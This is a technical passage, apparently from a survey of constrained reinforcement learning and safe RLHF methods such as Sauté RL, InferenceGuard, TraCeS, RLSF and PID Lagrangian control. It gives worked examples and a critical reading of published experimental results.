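$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_c(h_t) \le d$$

The rover may then enter tunnel A only after a report of no rocks. It may still hit some, so this is less strict than a limit on the actual cost of every episode. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these limits, at least one of the best policies doesn't randomise. In the two-step problem, the expected cost after choosing B is 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.2 and rules B out.

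A zero-harm limit has the same effect there. It allows only A, for a reward of 2 instead of 2.4. Because costs can't be negative, an average of zero requires a cost of zero in every episode, so all five kinds of limit are equivalent when set to zero. Ordinary training can't make a language model meet this limit exactly, because the model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Something outside the model has to block the harmful texts.

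### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A limit on every episode is hard to meet if the policy's state doesn't include the remaining budget. Suppose a delivery robot may scrape a wall at most three times per trip and reaches a narrow passage that causes up to two scrapes. It can go through if it has two or three scrapes left, but should take the long way round if it has only one. If its state contains only its position, it has to make the same choice in both cases. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains why leaving out the budget also undermines the usual algorithms. They choose the best action for each state separately, but without the budget in the state, the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in the others.

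Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought a solution from classical control theory into modern reinforcement learning. The name is short for "safety augmented", and the method has four steps:

1. The episode starts with a safety budget $z_0 = d$.
2. After each step, the program subtracts the cost and corrects for discounting: $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma$.
3. The policy and the critic receive $z_t$ as an extra part of the state.
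4. If $z_t$ falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward.

Any standard algorithm can then train the policy without a multiplier λ. Because costs are never negative, the remaining budget $z_t$ stays below zero once it falls there. Keeping $z_t$ at zero or above at every step is therefore equivalent to keeping the total cost within the limit.

In the second step, discounting makes an unused budget grow. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 1 grows to about 7.5 by step 200, enough for seven harms in a row. Sootla and colleagues used a safety discount factor of 1 in their experiments, so their budgets never grew.

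They prove that with an infinite penalty, a best policy with a finite expected task cost keeps every episode within the limit "almost surely", meaning except for events of probability zero. In practice the penalty is finite, so a policy may still exceed the limit if the extra reward outweighs the expected penalty. In the two-step problem, B earns 1 more than A and exceeds a budget of 0.2 half the time, so a one-off penalty rules it out only if it is greater than 2. However, increasing the penalty doesn't always help. On a simulated double pendulum, raising it to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but the number rose again at 10,000, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

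Each method was tested on 100 runs for each of five training seeds. On a pendulum task, three algorithms with the budget added kept every run within the limit, while methods that limit the average had runs that broke it. This is good evidence, but it doesn't establish that the limit holds "almost surely", because a policy that fails 0.6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 500 runs. On harder navigation tasks, a few runs did exceed the budget.

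On the double pendulum, a policy trained with the penalty but without the budget in its state left much of the budget unused and did its task worse. On the simpler task, removing the budget from the state made little difference, because all runs started from nearly the same position and used up the budget at a similar pace. With this method, a designer can also change the limit after training, if training has covered a range of starting budgets. The method doesn't prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test it with several limits at once.

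### A safety budget for text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, InferenceGuard, controls what the model writes without changing the model itself. The state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, and each token is an action.

InferenceGuard samples many 32-token continuations, scores them, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A critic, a separate network of about 0.7 billion parameters, predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how good it will be. It was trained on five sampled answers to each training prompt. InferenceGuard heavily penalises a continuation that has used up the budget or is predicted to do so. If a round yields no acceptable continuation, it tries once more and avoids the tokens that failed.

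The budget was 10, and the discount factor γ was 0.999, which has little effect in answers of about 128 tokens. The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety. They also tested a simpler search that generates 200 complete answers and picks one using either a fixed penalty for harm or the budget.

| Model | Method | Average cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
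|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | best of 200, fixed price | −0.72 | 54.20% | 58 |
| Alpaca-7B | best of 200, budget | 0.67 | 60.07% | 58 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | none | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | best of 200, fixed price | −3.62 | 85.80% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | best of 200, budget | −2.98 | 97.76% | 58 |
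| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

The best-of-200 rows are the most useful comparison, because only the selection rule differs. On both models, a fixed penalty per unit of cost led to a lower average cost but more answers over budget. The penalty keeps rewarding lower cost in answers that are already safe, whereas the budget matters only when an answer is about to exceed it.

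Despite the theoretical guarantee, nearly 9% of answers in the Alpaca result still went over budget. The guarantee assumes that a safe answer exists for the prompt and that the search finds the best policy, which a limited number of samples can't ensure. It also assumes that costs are never negative, but the raw scores from the Safe RLHF cost model are often below zero. If the program subtracts a negative cost, harmless text adds to the remaining budget and can make room for a harmful passage, much as harmless answers can offset harmful ones in an average across prompts. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the 100% for Beaver means that no answer exceeded the budget by that model's scores, and people might judge some of those answers differently.

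Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks for future work. Their budget also covers only one answer and resets for the next. A designer could carry it over from turn to turn to limit the whole conversation, but the search already takes 30 to 60 times as long as ordinary text generation.

### How far back credit has to reach

To enforce a limit on expected total cost, training has to trace every later cost back to the actions that made it more likely. Without discounting, it has to include costs up to the end of the episode. With discounting, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests stopping at the step after which the remaining cost can't exceed a small tolerance. If no step costs more than 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the stopping point is step 916 for a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and step 148 for γ = 0.95.

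A limit at every step can still require multi-step credit, because an action can affect the cost of later steps. If the limit in the two-step problem were 0.2 at each step, the first step would always meet it, but the second would meet it only if the model chose B at most 40% of the time. Training would need a separate multiplier for the second step and would have to trace that step's cost back to the first.

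A limit on the probability of a bad episode counts only the first harm in each episode. Credit for that harm must be assigned to the actions before it, and later harms add no penalty. In the clustered example, the model is penalized once, for the first harmful answer, so the limit does not discourage the other four.

A CVaR limit assigns blame only in the worst episodes, according to how far their total cost exceeds $\nu$. If the tail is the worst 1%, about 99 in 100 training episodes provide no information about how to reduce the tail cost, so the credit is very noisy.

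If a safety limit must hold in every episode, training has to assign blame to any action that could lead to exceeding the safety budget, however unlikely that is. This is possible only if training includes the rare bad outcomes or uses a critic that predicts them. Adding the remaining budget to the state helps the policy respond to past harm but doesn't show which actions will lead to harm later. In the five-answer conversation from the first section, the assistant still has its full budget when it agrees to the role-play, so the budget gives it no reason to decline.

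## How can verdicts on whole episodes be turned into costs for single steps?

The limits in the last section apply to costs already assigned to each step, but for many tasks nobody can write those costs down. A self-driving car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, which is fine at low speed on an empty road but dangerous at high speed or in bad weather. A person who watches the drive can still say whether it was acceptable. That verdict covers thousands of steps and doesn't show which steps caused any problem, what each one cost, or how much cost would have been too much.

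*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an easier version of the problem, in which the learner receives the sum of a run's rewards and estimates each step's reward by least squares. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) reduces the feedback to one good-or-bad label per run. It proves that learning is possible if the labels follow a parametric model, meaning a formula with a limited number of unknown constants.

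### The probability of "not yet violated"

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses such verdicts to train an agent under a safety limit when neither the cost function nor its threshold is known. The method assumes that violations are irreversible, so nothing the agent does later can make a rejected run acceptable. This holds for any total cost with a fixed threshold and no negative costs, but not when the agent can repair the damage, for instance by restoring a file it deleted.

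A recurrent network reads the run one step at a time and gives each step a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run has not yet become unacceptable:

$$P(\text{no violation by step } t) = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_t$$

No factor exceeds 1, so this probability can only stay level or fall. A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a small factor marks a sudden drop. The cost of a step is $-\ln f_t$, which turns the product into a sum. Here is a made-up run of four steps:

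| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The third step takes about 96% of the total cost of 0.96.

Training compares the final probability with the verdict. If the annotator accepts the run, the loss is $-\ln 0.38$, or about 0.97. If the annotator rejects it, the loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.38)$, or about 0.48. The loss depends only on the sum of the four costs, so a single verdict gives all four the same gradient. The network can learn to single out the third step only by comparing runs, if steps like it appear mostly in rejected runs and steps like the others also appear in accepted ones.

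### A limit without a threshold

The designer doesn't need to know the hidden threshold but does have to choose $d$, the share of runs that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues set it to 0.9, which amounts to a limit of 10% on the probability of a bad episode. Standard constrained algorithms need a limit on an expected sum, so the method uses

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\ln f_t\Big] \le -\ln d$$

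For $d = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.105. The average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so a policy that meets this limit has an average predicted probability of at least 0.9.

Meeting the original requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the cost limit. Suppose the network gives 95% of runs a probability of 1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 0.95, which satisfies the original requirement, but the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the limit. To stay within the limit, only about 2.3% of runs could be this bad. The limit used in training is therefore stricter than the designer's requirement, and it becomes stricter still as the network's probabilities for the bad runs approach 0.

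PPO with a Lagrange multiplier then uses $-\ln f_t$ as the cost. The policy and the cost critic also take the network's summary of the run so far as input. This summary serves a similar purpose to the remaining budget in Sauté RL.

These costs mark the step at which a run became unacceptable, which may come long after the decision that led to it. In the five-answer conversation from the first section, an accurate network would assign the cost to the fifth answer, and the critic would still have to attribute it to the second.

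The method also chooses which runs to label. The network predicts a typical cost and a spread for each step, and the annotator gets the runs whose total cost has the highest ratio of standard deviation to mean. A run with a predicted total of 0.1 ± 0.1 would come before one with 5 ± 0.5. In a test with 1,000 labelled runs per task, this rule kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks. When runs were chosen at random, the average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks but was lower than under this rule on five of the others.

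### Twelve simulated tasks

In four of the 12 simulated tasks, legged robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit. In another four, a robot circles an area without straying over a boundary for long, and in the remaining four, a robot runs down an avenue between two safety lines. Each unsafe step costs 1, and an episode becomes unacceptable when its total cost exceeds 25. A program used the true costs to produce the verdicts, but TraCeS received neither the costs nor the threshold.

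Each cell below gives the average reward and then the average cost. PPO-Lagrangian received the true costs. RLSF, described below, received the threshold but not the costs. The baseline is a simpler network that, like TraCeS, received neither. It estimates a threshold and a cost for each step.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | Baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
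| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3313 / 14.4 | 2221 / 5.8 | 3097 / 20.3 | 2885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3008 / 2.1 | 2469 / 0.5 | 2624 / 99.7 | 2373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1046 / 29.1 | 1578 / 20.4 | 1620 / 284.2 | 1611 / 17.1 |
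| Walker2d | 2682 / 10.3 | 2798 / 0.3 | 2491 / 16.7 | 2211 / 24.1 |
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | – | 655 / 33.3 | 591 / 21.4 |
| BallRun | 580 / 17.8 | – | 486 / 35.3 | 457 / 24.7 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | – | 569 / 13.3 | 568 / 23.3 |
| DroneRun | 459 / 33.2 | – | 446 / 18.1 | 440 / 13.6 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline exceeded 25 on seven. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on five, even though it had access to the true costs. The comparison is uneven because PPO-Lagrangian targets an average of exactly 25 and tends to oscillate around it, whereas TraCeS targets a stricter limit. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight shared tasks, but RLSF had both higher reward and lower cost on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

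The averages don't show whether TraCeS met its own target that 90% of runs be acceptable. The average on BallRun was 24.7, so many individual runs may have gone over 25.

The main experiments also gave the method more than one verdict per run. On eight tasks the program judged the run so far every 20 steps, so a full run of 1,000 steps came with 50 verdicts. On the other four tasks it did so every 5 steps. Because violations are irreversible, verdicts every 20 steps are equivalent to marking the 20-step stretch in which the run became unacceptable. The network had also trained on an existing set of labelled runs before policy training began.

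Low and colleagues tested a single verdict at the end of each run on four tasks, with 5,000 labelled runs. This was enough on Ant and CarRun, where the average cost was 16.6 and 6.2, but not on AntRun and HalfCheetah, where it was 26.6 and 50.8.

### Wrong labels and a human judge

Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random to imitate careless annotators. Each training run used 1,000 labelled episodes. The figures are average costs, and the cost limit is again 25.

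| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The paper describes the method as robust to moderate noise. That is fair for three of the tasks, but on Hopper the agent went over the limit with only 5% of labels wrong. On AntRun, reward fell from 494 to 310 as the share of wrong labels rose to 20%. Randomly flipped labels are probably also easier to handle than real mistakes. A person watching a robot could hardly tell 24 unsafe steps from 26, so human errors would cluster around the threshold, where the network most needs correct labels.

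In the human study, one person watched a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, and rejected any run in which it fell within 150 steps. There was no other reward. Each method was trained three times, with 100 labelled runs each time, and the annotator then judged 10 new runs from each trained policy without knowing which method had produced them. The runner stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS (66.7%), 15 with RLSF (50.0%) and 10 with the baseline (33.3%), so TraCeS's lead over RLSF could easily be chance. Any observer could also have marked the moment of a fall, so the study provides little evidence about harm that is hard to locate.

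### Giving every step the label of its segment

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An annotator judges whether anything unsafe happened in a segment of a run, which can range from a single step to the whole run. Each step has a hidden cost of 0 or 1, and the designer has to know how many unsafe steps to allow.

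As in TraCeS, Chirra and colleagues model the probability that a segment is safe as the product of its steps' probabilities of being safe. They found this product hard to train on directly because it gets close to zero in long segments. Even if each step is 99% likely to be safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. They instead copy the segment's label to every step and train an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, a step's estimated chance of being safe is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. If that share is below half, the step gets a cost of 1.

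Suppose a car brakes in 100 segments, and 60 of them are unsafe because drivers tend to brake near hazards. Braking then gets a cost of 1, although it is harmless. A truly unsafe step also gets a cost of 1, because every segment that contains it is unsafe. If the labels are correct and cover every situation, the learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

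The overestimate makes the policy too cautious. In the Car Circle task, raising the limit to compensate improved performance, but nobody can tell in advance how far to raise it without losing the guarantee. TraCeS fits the product itself, so it can attribute a rejection to one costly step without blaming the others. Its errors can go in either direction, so it has no such guarantee.

With simulated labels, RLSF reached about 80% of the performance of the best run with known costs on seven of 11 benchmark tasks. In Point Circle, 1.9% of its steps were unsafe, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for two methods that imitate good runs. However, four of the 11 tasks and all three driving scenarios used a label for every step. In the four benchmark tasks, the robot touched small obstacles only briefly, so longer segments were too coarse. In the driving scenarios, an untrained policy was so unsafe that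 every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, leaving the classifier no safe examples.

Low and colleagues gave RLSF the same kind of checkpoint labels as TraCeS. RLSF is designed for labels that answer a different question, so their comparison may understate its performance.

### Comparing two runs

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) ask annotators to choose the safer of two runs and to label each run safe or unsafe. As in the cost model of Safe RLHF, they fit a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and use the labels to fix the zero point. In their model, a run's score is the discounted sum of its step costs.

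Li and colleagues argue that such a model can rank every run correctly and still be wrong about whether the average cost is within the limit. In many control tasks, one accident leads to others, so a few runs have enormous costs. For example, if the limit is 5 and nine runs cost 1 while a tenth costs 100, the average is 10.9, which is over the limit. Measured from the limit, the true costs are −4 for the nine runs and +95 for the tenth. A model that learned −4 and +6 would rank all ten correctly and put each on the correct side of zero, but its average would be −3, so the limit would appear to be met.

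Their remedy is a "dead zone" of width $\delta$ above zero. Training now pushes the cost of an unsafe run above $\delta$ instead of merely above zero:

$$-\ln \sigma(\hat C - \delta)$$

Li and colleagues prove that this always raises the learned cost of unsafe runs compared with ordinary training, but not that the learned costs match the true ones. In the example, the tenth run would need a learned cost above +36 before the average exceeded zero, so $\delta$ would have to be around 30. A smaller value would fail to reveal the harm in the average, and a needlessly large one would make the policy too cautious. Choosing $\delta$ well requires knowing roughly how bad the worst runs are, which a safe/unsafe label doesn't show. Li and colleagues also add a term that spreads out the learned costs to give training a clearer signal. They report that the method matched the true safety requirements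 more closely than earlier methods and did better on both safety and reward.

### Steps that only accompany harm

All three methods face the problem that different costs can explain the same labels. Suppose the assistant agrees to a role-play in exactly the training conversations where it later gives a harmful answer, and annotators reject all of them. In TraCeS, a total cost of 3 predicts a 5% chance of acceptance. This total fits the labels equally well whether it is assigned entirely to the agreement, entirely to the harmful answer, or half to each.

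This makes no difference to predictions while the two steps always occur together, but training can change the policy so that they no longer do. If the whole cost is assigned to the agreement, the policy learns to decline role-plays, including harmless ones, and the learned cost drops to zero. If a user then asks for the dangerous instructions directly and the assistant provides them, the learned cost stays at zero. The limit therefore appears to be met and λ falls, while the training signal gives no sign that the true cost exceeds the limit.

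Fresh labels can correct the error. When annotators reject new conversations that contain the harmful answer without the role-play, only a cost on the harmful answer can explain the rejections. But this correction comes only after the policy has caused harm and someone has labelled it. A checkpoint verdict, given partway through a conversation, can correct the error sooner. If the annotator also judges the conversation right after the assistant agrees to the role-play and finds it acceptable so far, the agreement can't have much cost, so most of the 3 must be assigned to later steps.

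Low and colleagues tested how much checkpoints matter by placing them 20, 40 or 100 steps apart, again with 1,000 labelled runs. On Walker2d, the average cost rose from 22.6 at 20 steps to 29.6 at 40 and 28.0 at 100, while reward fell from 1,657 to about 1,400. On Hopper, the cost rose from 18.0 to 24.5 and 26.3. Results on Ant were slightly better with fewer checkpoints. Much of the benefit also came from labels collected during training. On four tasks, starting the network without any earlier labelled runs still produced policies with average costs of 17.7 to 23.5, though their rewards were lower than in the main experiments.

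An unknown threshold adds another ambiguity. In runs of 1,000 steps, adding 0.01 to the cost of every step and 10 to the threshold doesn't change the baseline's predictions for whole runs. But if the training algorithm discounts costs at γ = 0.99, the added costs total only about 1, so the limit is looser by about 9. Low and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity contributed to the baseline's erratic results. They also say that their own costs are useful substitutes for the hidden true costs but don't recover them.

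A designer can rule out some wrong explanations by hiding irrelevant information from the network. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from a simple robot, without showing the network that robot's own speed and acceleration, and then used the costs to train a four-legged robot with no new labels. On a circling task, 0.18% of the four-legged robot's steps were unsafe, compared with 0.63% when it was trained on the true costs. On a task with obstacles, its cost was 37.3, under the limit of 40, compared with 40.9 when trained on the true costs. These results suggest that learned costs can still work after a large change of policy, but they come from only two tasks and three training seeds, and the costs for the obstacle task were learned from step-by-step labels.

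### Are verdicts harder to learn from than step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that misplaced rewards often do no harm. In their setting, a dataset records the total reward of each run, and the learner fits step rewards to those totals by least squares. For a new policy, the error in its estimated total reward is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$$

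apart from constants and logarithmic terms. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $n$ is the number of runs, and totals lie between 0 and 1. The coverage number $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data.

$C$ refers to single steps. If the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps and the new policy always makes the same 20 choices, $C$ can be as low as 2, even though the new policy's whole run is $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely as it was under the old policy.

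The proof relies on runs that pass through the same state, because these combine different beginnings with different endings. If the learned rewards were too high for some beginnings and too low for others, some combinations would have the wrong total, and the error would show up in the data. Any remaining errors cancel out in the new policy's runs as well as in the data. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to a power of $H$.

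In the role-play example, the harmful answer never appears in the data without the role-play. The new policy takes a step that the old one never took, so $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Language models lose most of the benefit in general, because their state is the entire text so far and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole runs.

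The theorem concerns rewards, and whether it carries over to a safety limit depends on the label:

- *A total cost*, such as the number of collisions, behaves like a total reward. The error bound applies to every policy that the data cover, so a designer can tighten the limit by the size of the possible error.
- *A comparison* reveals only differences between runs. The corresponding theorem bounds the error in those differences, which is enough to find the best policy but not to tell whether its cost is below a limit.
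- *An accept/reject verdict* isn't a sum, and the reassuring result can fail completely.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that for summed rewards, whole-run labels are worse than step labels by a factor of $H$, which no algorithm can avoid. But if a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, as with the verdict "nothing unsafe happened", a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ runs, even with good coverage of single steps.

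If an untrained policy has an even chance of a mistake at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million is acceptable, and all the others get the same verdict. The driving scenarios in RLSF had this problem. It is less severe when harm is rare, because each acceptable run shows that all of its steps were safe. Ren and Xie also give conditions under which the number of runs needed grows only as a power of $H$, but they assume that the rule for combining steps into a verdict is known, whereas TraCeS has a hidden threshold. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning (2025)* also reports a fundamental gap between episode-level and step-level feedback for learners that collect their own data.

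If the learner can restart a run from the middle, it can estimate a step's advantage directly by having a fixed policy $\mu$ finish the run many times. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as step rewards does not change which policy is best, while using $\mu$'s action values can lead to the wrong policy.

The same algebra works for costs if the limit is also reduced by the expected cost of $\mu$, because a policy's cost advantages sum to its expected cost minus that of $\mu$. In the two-step problem from earlier, if $\mu$ always chooses B, its expected cost is 0.5. Choosing A then has a cost advantage of −0.5, choosing B has a cost advantage of 0, and the limit falls from 0.2 to −0.3. The policy must choose A at least 60% of the time, so it can choose B at most 40% of the time, as before.

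## Why do trained policies overshoot a safety limit, and what can be guaranteed?

With multi-step credit, the two-step problem has a solution that meets the limit exactly, in which the model picks B 40% of the time and λ is 2, but training may never settle there. Suppose training adjusts the chance of B and λ directly, in very small steps of equal size, and starts from a 60% chance of B with λ already at 2. The two values then cycle.

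| Point in the cycle | Chance of B | Expected cost (limit 0.2) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.3 | 2.0, rising |
| One quarter | 40%, falling | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Halfway | 20% | 0.1 | 2.0, falling |
| Three quarters | 40%, rising | 0.2 | 1.8 |

λ is at its highest when the cost has fallen back to the limit, so training keeps pushing the cost below it. λ is then at its lowest by the time the cost has risen back to the limit, so the cost overshoots. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.2, but the policy exceeds the limit half the time. With larger steps, the cycle also widens. At a step size of 0.1, its width doubles about every 555 updates until the chance of B reaches 0 or 1.

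### A penalty that arrives late

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the cycle using control theory. The usual update adds the current excess cost to λ, so λ is a running total of past excesses. This is integral control, and a lag of a quarter of a cycle is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Existing convergence proofs don't remove the problem, because they require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

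Their remedy is a standard controller with three terms, proportional, integral and derivative (PID):

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D D_k\big)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I_k$ is the running total of these differences (never below zero), and $D_k$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants $K$ sets the strength of one term.

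In the cycle above, a proportional term with $K_P = 2$ would add 0.2 to λ at the start, when the cost is 0.1 over the limit. The penalty would reach 2.2 when the cost is highest, instead of a quarter of a cycle later, and the oscillation would die out. The derivative term acts even earlier. With $K_D = 4$, it adds 0.2 when the cost rises from 0.10 to 0.15, which is still under the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the other two vanish once the cost settles at the limit, where λ must still be 2.

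Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the limit applies to the undiscounted total cost. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most environments. A much larger $K_I$ removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of $K_I$ in all four environments of the main comparison. Reward stayed high in the environment where the researchers examined it most closely.

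Sootla and colleagues had less success with PID control. Even after a lot of tuning, they saw no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, PID control had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the Lagrangian method. Better control of λ steadies the average cost but doesn't target the worst episodes. Sootla and colleagues' own method, which adds the remaining budget to the state, had an average cost of 0.2.

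The right controller settings also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but requires λ to be 10 times as large, so the old settings react too slowly. This matters for RLHF, where the scale of a learned reward is somewhat arbitrary. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, and in their tests this made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

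### Making the last policy the good one

Proofs for ordinary Lagrangian training usually cover the average over all the policies that training passes through. A developer releases one of them, normally the last. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, offer a guarantee for that one. Their algorithm first predicts the next policy and the next λ, and then uses the predictions to make the actual update. In their language-model experiments, it replaces the current excess $g_t$ in the update of λ with

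$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$$

If the cost was 0.3 over the limit at the last update and is 0.1 over now, the corrected signal is 0.1 + (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.1. λ therefore starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit, which avoids the overshoot. Over many updates, the corrections in brackets add up to the current excess, apart from a constant. This makes the method close to adding a proportional term with $K_P = K_I$, except that it acts on the logarithm of λ.

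Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the distance to the best policy and the best λ then shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update, up to a fixed multiple. This holds if training can set the probability of every answer freely. For a neural network, they prove only that training gets close to the solution, and how close depends on the errors in each update.

The guarantee applies only when each prompt gets one answer with one set of scores and the policy has no influence on the next prompt. It doesn't cover conversations or agents, where λ may lag in the same way and the cost estimates are also less reliable.

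Li, Ju and Shroff give an example in which a model chooses between two answers and the best policy picks the riskier one 30% of the time. At a step size of 0.6, ordinary updates move away from this solution and optimistic ones converge to it. However, the KL penalty damps the cycle, and a linear approximation around the solution suggests that ordinary updates would also converge at step sizes below about 0.24. In their Alpaca-7B experiment, they deliberately chose steps large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method ended within the safety limit, while the ordinary one became less safe. This is evidence that optimistic updates protect against poor tuning, but not that they beat a well-tuned baseline.

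### Harm outside the credit window

Even a perfectly timed λ can't help if the algorithm doesn't attribute harm to the decision that caused it. This attribution depends on GAE's parameter $w$. Consider a version of the two-step problem in which the harm after B comes 20 steps later. The cost critic hasn't learned to predict this harm, so its estimate is the same after A as after B. Without discounting, GAE then attributes an average cost of $0.5 \times w^{20}$ to B, when the correct value is 0.5.

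A larger $w$ includes more of the harm but also more unrelated cost. In the table below, each of the next 200 steps has an unrelated random cost with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column gives the λ at which the extra reward of 1 for choosing B balances the cost charged to B.

| $w$ | Cost charged to B | Noise in one episode | λ that balances A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | none |
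| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 16.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.0 |

At $w = 0$ the result is the same as with single-step credit, and λ rises forever. At intermediate values of $w$, if the algorithm measures the total cost from finished episodes, as Stooke and colleagues do, λ still responds to the violation despite the critic's error. It keeps rising until even the small share of harm that reaches B outweighs the reward. Training can therefore still reach the right policy, but it spends longer over the limit on the way.

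This correction makes other behaviour worse. At λ = 16.4, training would reject an action with a reward of 1 and an immediate expected cost of 0.1, because 1 − 1.64 is negative, even though the action is well worth taking at the correct λ of 2. With a short credit window, making a model cautious enough about delayed harm therefore makes it too cautious about immediate harm. If the algorithm caps λ, as RePO does, λ may never get high enough to control delayed harm.

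Critics tend to underestimate delayed harm for two reasons. First, harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 ends in harm and training uses batches of 200, about 82% of batches contain no harm, and each of these pulls the critic's forecast towards zero. The occasional batch with a harm raises the forecast sharply, so it may be right on average over a long time but too low during most updates. Second, many critics learn each forecast largely from the next one. In the extreme case, information about a harm moves back only one step per pass through the data, so it takes 20 passes to reach a decision 20 steps earlier. By then the policy may have changed.

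Small errors also add up over a long horizon. If a cost model scores every step 0.001 too low, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 0.1 too low, because the discount weights add up to 100. A policy with a true cost of 0.15 would then appear to meet a limit of 0.05. At γ = 0.9, the same error would make the total only 0.01 too low.

### Learning a limit from yes-or-no answers

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use no reward model, cost model or critic. They treat safe RLHF as a constrained MDP that continues indefinitely, with a discount factor γ. The state is the prompt and the interaction so far, and each step has hidden helpfulness and harmlessness values between 0 and 1. The safety limit requires total discounted harmlessness to be at least $b$. This is equivalent to an upper limit on total discounted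 cost if the cost of a step is one minus its harmlessness.

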